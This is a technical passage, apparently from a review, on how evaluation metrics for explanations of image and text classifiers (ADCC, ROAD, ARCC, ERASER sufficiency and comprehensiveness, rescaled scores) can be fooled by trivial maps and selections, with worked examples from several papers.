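HalfCAM can compete with many real maps on ADCC despite its complexity of 50%, because theirs is almost as high. On ResNeXt-101, Smooth Grad-CAM++ had a complexity of 49.2%, a drop of 9.5% and an ADCC of 73.0%. With the same drop, HalfCAM would have an ADCC of 73.1%.

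A darker map might score even higher. A value of 0.25 everywhere would give an ADCC of 0.84 if the drop were still 20%, and 0.75 if it were 40%. The best value depends on how well the network handles dim images, not on where the evidence is. A stronger penalty on complexity would not solve the problem, since it would only favour a darker uniform map.

### Removing pixels in both orders

The replacement for Average Drop comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Their procedure is called ROAD, for "remove and debias". It removes pixels in two orders, the most relevant first and the least relevant first, and checks how well the classifier copes. Domeniconi and colleagues turn this into a single score in three steps:

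1. Remove the least relevant 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, and record the class probability each time.
2. Do the same for the most relevant pixels.
3. Subtract the second set of probabilities from the first and average the four differences.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.80, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.40 when the least relevant pixels are removed first, and 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 when the most relevant are removed first. The differences are 0.40, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.35, so the ROAD score is 0.46.

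HalfCAM gives all but two pixels the same value. If the evaluator breaks ties at random, both tests remove the same kind of random selection of pixels, so HalfCAM should score about zero.

The "debias" part concerns how removed pixels are filled in. Rong and colleagues worried that the shape of the removed region could reveal the class. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, using only the black-and-white masks made from saliency maps. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

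They therefore replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, which is harder to spot than a flat colour. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, solving a system of linear equations gives all the missing values at once. They then add a little random noise to hide the regularity.

The two removal orders gave unrelated rankings of eight saliency methods with a flat fill (a rank correlation of 0.01), but the correlation rose to 0.58 with the new fill. The new fill also largely removed the need to retrain the classifier on altered images, which an earlier benchmark had done. Without retraining, scoring one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

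A correlation of 0.58 still leaves plenty of disagreement. Duan, Li and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ranked eight saliency methods with ROAD in four settings (two network-dataset pairs, each with both removal orders). None of the correlations between the rankings was above 0.8, their threshold for strong agreement. They also object that the filled pixels have real values and may still influence the prediction. These problems make it hard to tell with ROAD which of two good methods is better. They matter less for HalfCAM, because a random selection of pixels is the same in both tests whatever the fill.

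### From ADCC to ARCC

Domeniconi and colleagues put ROAD in the place of one minus Average Drop and call the result ARCC:

ARCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD).

If HalfCAM had a ROAD score of 0.01, its ARCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 100) = 0.03, compared with an ADCC of 0.71 in the earlier example. In the paper's tests, HalfCAM, the almost full map and a map of random values all got low scores on both ROAD and ARCC.

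The formula does not work for negative ROAD scores, which can occur. With a coherency of 1, a complexity of 0.5 and a ROAD score of −0.4, which would mean that the map ranks the pixels roughly backwards, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 − 2.5) = 6, far above the score of a perfect map. An evaluator has to set negative values to zero or a small positive number before applying the formula.

ROAD also depends on the classifier's initial confidence. Average Drop is relative to the probability on the full image, but ROAD subtracts one probability from another. If the class probability starts at 0.4 and never rises as pixels are removed, ROAD can't exceed 0.4 and ARCC can't exceed 0.67, however good the map is. Comparing methods on one network is therefore safer than comparing networks.

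Domeniconi and colleagues kept complexity and coherency in the composite because ROAD ignores the size of the values in a map. They showed this by raising every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of 1/8. A value of 0.01 becomes 0.56, so a dark background turns grey, but the pixels keep the same ranking. ROAD stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

Conversely, darkening a map can raise its ARCC without improving its ranking of the pixels, as one of their own experiments probably shows. RefineCAM, their method for sharpening maps, multiplies the maps from several layers of a network. They compared this product with the geometric mean of the maps, which is a root of the product and so ranks the pixels identically.

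| Method | ARCC, geometric mean | ARCC, product |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| LayerCAM | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Score-CAM | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 0.12 |

They suggest that multiplication filters out noise better. But the two versions should have the same ROAD score, apart from the noise in the fill, so the differences must come from complexity and coherency. A darker background can make a map easier to read, which may justify some reward, but it doesn't show that the method has found the classifier's evidence more accurately.

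### The test with known object pixels

Domeniconi and colleagues used their images of coloured shapes on *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds to test which metrics favour correct maps. The six classes are filled and empty circles, squares and triangles, and each shape has a random colour, size, rotation and position. They scored ten saliency methods on four networks and measured how closely each map matched the shape's pixels.

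The measure of agreement was cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of corresponding pixel values, divided by the product of the two maps' lengths as vectors. Multiplying every value in a map by the same positive number doesn't change it, so any uniform map gets the same similarity, equal to the square root of the shape's share of the image. For a shape that covers 1% of the image, both Fake-CAM and HalfCAM would get about 0.1.

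ARCC had the highest correlation with this similarity, and Average Drop had the lowest. On FunnyBirds, where the answer key is instead an average of three scores, ARCC and ROAD were about equal. The three scores measure whether the map covers the parts the classifier needs, whether its importance values match the effect of removing each part, and whether it changes appropriately with the class.

ARCC may have done better than ROAD on the shapes because many of them are small. A good map of a small shape is mostly dark, so complexity alone gives some indication of the map's quality. If the evidence filled half of the image, the complexity penalty would lower the score of a correct map. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their images lack the variety of natural scenes and plan to add more kinds of objects and backgrounds.

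The random positions are good for testing saliency methods, since a map can't match the shapes by always marking the middle. But they also make the experiment weak evidence of how ARCC behaves on ordinary photographs, where many objects are in the middle.

### What a centre map might score

The three trivial maps that Domeniconi and colleagues tried rank the pixels randomly or not at all. A centre Gaussian does rank them, and on centred photographs its ranking is often useful. It would also do very well on the other two parts of ARCC, coherency and complexity. Its coherency is 1 because it is the same for every image. The evaluator can make its complexity as low as they like by narrowing the Gaussian, which lowers its average value without changing the ranking.

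Its ARCC would therefore be close to 3 / (2 + 1/ROAD). A ROAD score of 0.1 would give 0.25, and a score of 0.2 would give 0.43. For comparison, the unrefined methods in the 2026 results had average ARCCs between 0.07 and 0.58 on ImageNet, and 33 of the 40 were below 0.43. (The CAM variants among them used the shallowest layer, where their maps are usually noisy.)

The results of Gupta and colleagues give a rough idea of the likely ROAD score. Insertion amounts to removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, so insertion minus deletion closely resembles ROAD, but with a simpler fill. The table shows insertion minus deletion for Imagenette and for the version made from corner crops.

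| Map | Imagenette | Corner crops |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Centred Gaussian | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Gradient times input | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The centre Gaussian did well on insertion alone, but its deletion score was high, at 0.66, so subtracting deletion from insertion removes most of its advantage. On the corner crops, the advantage disappears completely. The difference between the two scores seems to handle the centre map much better than insertion alone.

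A ROAD score of 0.08 would give the Gaussian an ARCC of about 0.21. That is no better than a weak saliency method, but higher than 11 of the 40 averages in the 2026 results. The estimate is rough because the images, networks and fills were different, and because the differences in the table vary a good deal. Fong and Vedaldi's method, for example, changes from 0.01 to 0.38. Scoring a centre Gaussian with ARCC on the same 1,000 ImageNet images would test the estimate directly.

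Hiding the shape of the removed region would not affect this result much. A centre map removes the same region from every photograph, so the region's shape carries no information about the class. The map's ROAD score comes from the position of the objects.

### No support for wrong labels

Gupta and colleagues proposed a requirement, soundness, that neither composite includes. They compare a saliency map to a proof that the classifier detects a certain label in an image. A proof system should be complete, meaning it can prove true statements, and sound, meaning it can't prove false ones. Most faithfulness scores measure only completeness.

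Their version asks the method for a separate map for each label. If f is the label's probability on the full image and g is the insertion score of its map, then

completeness = g/f and soundness = f/g,

with both capped at 1 and a lower limit on very small probabilities. The worst label determines the result for each image.

In one photograph, the classifier gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. A version of the method with little smoothing produced a map for "desktop computer" with an insertion score of 0.29, more than twice the original probability, so its soundness was only 0.44. With more smoothing, the insertion score fell to 0.15 and soundness rose to 0.89, although the version with little smoothing had scored better on completeness.

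A mask that is the same for every class can get a good soundness score because producing it involves no search for evidence for the wrong label. The masker of Phang and colleagues receives no label and returns one mask per image. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, it marked both animals whichever label was being tested. The masker's overall soundness was 0.84, the same as that of Gupta and colleagues' own method, and they call this "cheating", even if unintentional. When they made their own method reuse the correct label's map, its soundness rose considerably and its completeness did not fall.

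If an evaluator simply applied the keep-everything mask, g would equal f for every label, and completeness and soundness would both be a perfect 1. The insertion score prevents this by testing every number of kept pixels, so a map that doesn't rank the pixels is reduced to a random order. A random map can still score well on soundness because it gives little support to any label, including the wrong ones. In the paper's comparison, the random map had a soundness of 0.69, higher than the 0.60 for Fong and Vedaldi's method, but its completeness was 0.38.

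The centred Gaussian had a soundness of 0.71 and a completeness of 0.64. Only one of the five earlier methods tested had higher completeness. On the corner crops, the Gaussian's soundness fell to 0.54 and its completeness to 0.50. Requiring soundness therefore does not reliably exclude a centre map when the objects are in the middle.

Gupta and colleagues added a check for methods that reuse one map. They measured completeness for labels other than the most likely one, using images where the second most likely label has a probability of at least 0.01. A method designed to explain each plausible label should do well, but Phang and colleagues' masker and the "cheating" version of Gupta and colleagues' own method both did badly.

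They did not apply this check to the centred Gaussian. The Gaussian should do badly when the second label belongs to something near the edge, but it could still pass when both labels describe things in the middle, as a desk and the computer on it often are. Testing it on images with two labelled objects in different places would avoid this problem, much as the difficult subset of the pointing game does.

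## Full and empty selections in text explanations

An explanation of a text classifier's decision is often a selection of words, such as "gorgeous" and "seductive" in a positive film review. The selection is a mask over tokens (the words or pieces of words that the model reads). Selecting every word or none is the text version of the keep-everything or keep-nothing mask. Selecting every word scores well on both standard metrics for these explanations unless the evaluator limits the selection's length.

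### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The two scores became standard through *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the words that support each answer. If the model's confidence in its prediction is f on the full text, s on the selected words alone and r on the rest of the text, then

sufficiency = f − s and comprehensiveness = f − r.

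A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the selected words alone should preserve the model's confidence, and a high comprehensiveness score, because removing them should reduce it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the two scores can rank two explanations in opposite orders. For example, if a review praises a film in two places, selecting only one of them may give good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, since the other still supports the prediction.

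The scores of the trivial selections depend on only one more number, e, the model's confidence in the same prediction on empty text.

| Selection | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Every word | 0 | f − e |
| No words | f − e | 0 |

Few selections do better than the full text on either score, as with the keep-everything mask for images. Neither formula includes the number of words, whereas the saliency metric for images favours small crops.

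An empty selection always has a comprehensiveness of 0. Its sufficiency is good if the model gives the same answer to empty text as to the full text, with similar confidence, which can happen when one class is the model's default.

### Rescaling by the empty text

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found such a case in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, when they scored selections made by people. In one of their datasets, WikiAttack, annotators marked the personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. They marked nothing in a comment that wished the reader a good day, and the classifier's default was "no attack". The empty selection had a sufficiency of 0.971, on a reversed scale where 1 is best, and a comprehensiveness of 0.

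Carton and colleagues therefore measure both scores against the gap between full and empty text, f − e, which they call the null difference:

rescaled sufficiency = (s − e) / (f − e)

rescaled comprehensiveness = (f − r) / (f − e)

They limit both results to the range from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Suppose a model is 90% confident on the full text and 80% confident on empty text, so the null difference is 0.10. The third selection in the table is invented, and the model is 88% confident on that selection alone and 83% confident on the text without it.

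| Selection | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Rescaled sufficiency | Rescaled comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every word | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| No words | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some words | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Before rescaling, the empty selection seems to do well because it loses only 10 points of confidence, and the third selection seems to do poorly because its comprehensiveness is only 0.07. Both impressions are misleading, since no more than 10 points depended on the text. Rescaling corrects them, but it also gives the full selection a perfect 1 on both scores.

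Carton and colleagues applied the rescaling to six datasets. Three involve classifying a single text (WikiAttack and two sets of film reviews), and three involve comparing a text with a question or claim (MultiRC, FEVER and E-SNLI). It changed several results for RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four models:

- On WikiAttack, sufficiency had been higher for harmless comments than for attacks, although annotators marked less than 5% of the words in harmless comments. After rescaling, those selections were barely more informative than empty ones.
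- On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, comprehensiveness had differed between supported and refuted claims. Rescaling made the two about equal, so the difference came from the model's bias towards one answer.
- On the longer film reviews and on MultiRC, a reading test, a similar difference between classes remained, so the model's bias could not explain it.

Before rescaling, human selections also scored worse on sufficiency with RoBERTa than with simpler models on five of the six datasets. Rescaling largely corrected this. If a simple model is never very confident, its confidence cannot fall much, whatever the selection.

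A small null difference makes the rescaled scores unstable. In the worked example, changing s by one percentage point changes rescaled sufficiency by 0.1. Carton and colleagues found very high rescaled scores for logistic regression on short film reviews, and traced them to the model's low confidence, often between 0.5 and 0.7. When a model is at least as confident on empty text as on the full text, Carton and colleagues set the null difference to 0, which leaves the rescaled scores undefined.

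Rescaling also gives a score of 0 to empty selections that are correct. The WikiAttack annotators followed their instructions when they marked nothing in a harmless comment, because it contained no attack. In both versions of the scores, their empty selection gets the same score as one from a method that failed to find anything.

Carton and colleagues recognised that selecting the entire text could score well on both measures. They propose removing random words from a selection and tracking how its scores fall. A slow fall in sufficiency suggests that the selection contains irrelevant or redundant words. But for the full text, this test only measures how well the model performs on random subsets of the words. If every word matters, the full text would rightly pass.

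### Fixed lengths and random selections

DeYoung and colleagues avoid the full selection by controlling length. For every method that scores words by importance, they keep the same number of top-ranked words, equal to the average length of the human selections in that dataset. These averages range from about 1% of the text for medical trial reports to 27% for E-SNLI's short sentence pairs. In a second version, they select the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results.

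Fixing the selection length prevents a method from gaining by selecting more words than others, but one length rarely suits every text, just as one mask area rarely suits every image.

If a model barely needs the text, almost any selection has good sufficiency, even at a fixed length. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also report scores for random selections, averaged over 10 runs. The table shows some of their results for the averaged version. Attention uses the weights that the network gives to the words.

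| Dataset and score | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sufficiency | 0.330 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 |
| BoolQ, sufficiency | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 |
| FEVER, sufficiency | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 |
| E-SNLI, sufficiency | 0.487 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 |
| E-SNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 |

On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, attention had a sufficiency of 0.022, where lower is better, but random words had 0.005. Attention's low score therefore mostly reflects a model whose confidence hardly changes when it loses most of the passage. Across all seven datasets, 7 of the 21 sufficiency scores for real methods were no better than random. LIME beat random selections on both scores on every dataset.

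The benchmark's table has no text equivalent of the centre mask, such as a selection of the first or last words. Such a selection would be a useful control for reviews that end with a verdict, because random selection does not favour any position.

### How models respond to cut text

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both test the model on fragments that few people would write. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) argues that the scores therefore depend on the model's behaviour on such fragments, which may have little to do with its behaviour on normal text.

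Hsia and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a second network to an existing classifier to detect whether the input is an ordinary text, a selection on its own or a text with the selection removed. Ordinary texts go to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations stay the same. For a selection alone, the system reports 100% confidence in the prediction, and for a text without its selection, 0%.

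On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 and that of LIME from 0.38 to 0.82. Random selections rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's original score. (The published table gives identical random scores for film reviews and BoolQ, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

Rescaling would not prevent this trick. With s = 1 and r = 0, both rescaled scores reach their limit of 1 whenever the model is less confident on empty text than on the full text. Random selections might not reveal it either, because Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each explanation method, and a detector trained on LIME's selections might treat random ones as ordinary text.

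The demonstration requires a deliberately altered model, but the form of the cut text can also affect ordinary models. Carton and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on human selections alone, which improved its accuracy on such selections in four of the six datasets, most clearly in E-SNLI. Part of the original loss in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar format rather than from missing information.

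The score also depends on how the evaluator removes words. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give the example of a review calling a film gorgeous, witty and seductive. The model is 78% confident that the full review is positive and 50% confident on empty text. If the evaluator deletes every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive", the model's confidence is 72%, for a rescaled sufficiency of 0.79. If the evaluator instead replaces the other words with random words from other texts, confidence is 61% and the score falls to 0.39.

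### Empty and full references for language models

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English datasets, comparing each selection with 50 random selections of the same length. When they deleted the unselected words, the real selections beat the random ones in less than half of the comparisons in 18 of 56 settings. They call these explanations worse than random, which is too strong for some of them, since half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%.

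They also scored explanations made of reasoning steps instead of words, using larger models. Their results disagreed with the ERASER scores in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of these only the ERASER score was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on commonsense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 because removing almost any steps would have disrupted the answer, but the selected steps beat random steps only 19% of the time.

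Several recent studies still use an empty reference, but they define it differently. Basu and Chakraborty keep the instruction to the model and leave out only the text. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a study of human-rights court cases, uses Carton and colleagues' rescaled scores with all the text masked. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scales the probability of a generated sentence between its values for the full prompt and for an empty context. The choice of reference can greatly change the score. If the model's confidence is 90% on the full text and 85% on the selection, rescaled sufficiency is 0.5 when confidence on the empty reference is 80%, but 0.88 when it is 50%.

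An empty reference does not control for the number of words kept, as Huang and Chan (2026) show in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They examined "soft" versions of the two scores, which keep each word with a probability equal to its importance and scale the result by the effect of an all-zero input. Giving every word an importance of 1 would again yield 1 on both scores. On film reviews, random importance values kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132 (higher is better), while DeepLIFT, a real attribution method, kept 20 words and scored 0.087.

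To solve this, they raise all the importance values to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. Random values then had the lowest average sufficiency for both language models tested, but they still beat several real methods on comprehensiveness. On BoolQ, every method averaged more than 1.5 with one of the models, on a scale where 1 is the effect of removing everything. Removing part of the text must have changed the output more than an all-zero input did, so the empty reference was not the extreme case that the scale requires.

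*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) controls length more directly, by changing the same number of tokens for every method and matching a random baseline to the average number. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the lowest and highest possible scores depend on the model, and proposes a normalised score to correct for this when comparing models.

Language models also make the null difference harder to interpret. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removal tests are unreliable for language models, because a model may ignore the text and answer from stored knowledge, or refuse to respond to unnatural input. If it answers from stored knowledge, f and e are nearly equal and the rescaled scores become unstable. An empty selection would then be a fair explanation, because the answer barely depended on the text.

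In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ask language models whether a user's suggestion influenced an answer, then check by removing the suggestion. Their score averages the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it does not. Always crediting the suggestion scores 0.50, as does never crediting it or guessing at random. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the others, which gives a score of 0.53.

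A slightly less trivial rule, which attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match, still scored between 0.76 and 0.89, although it uses no information about why the model gave that answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report results for matching answers only, where the rule always gives the same response and scores 0.50.
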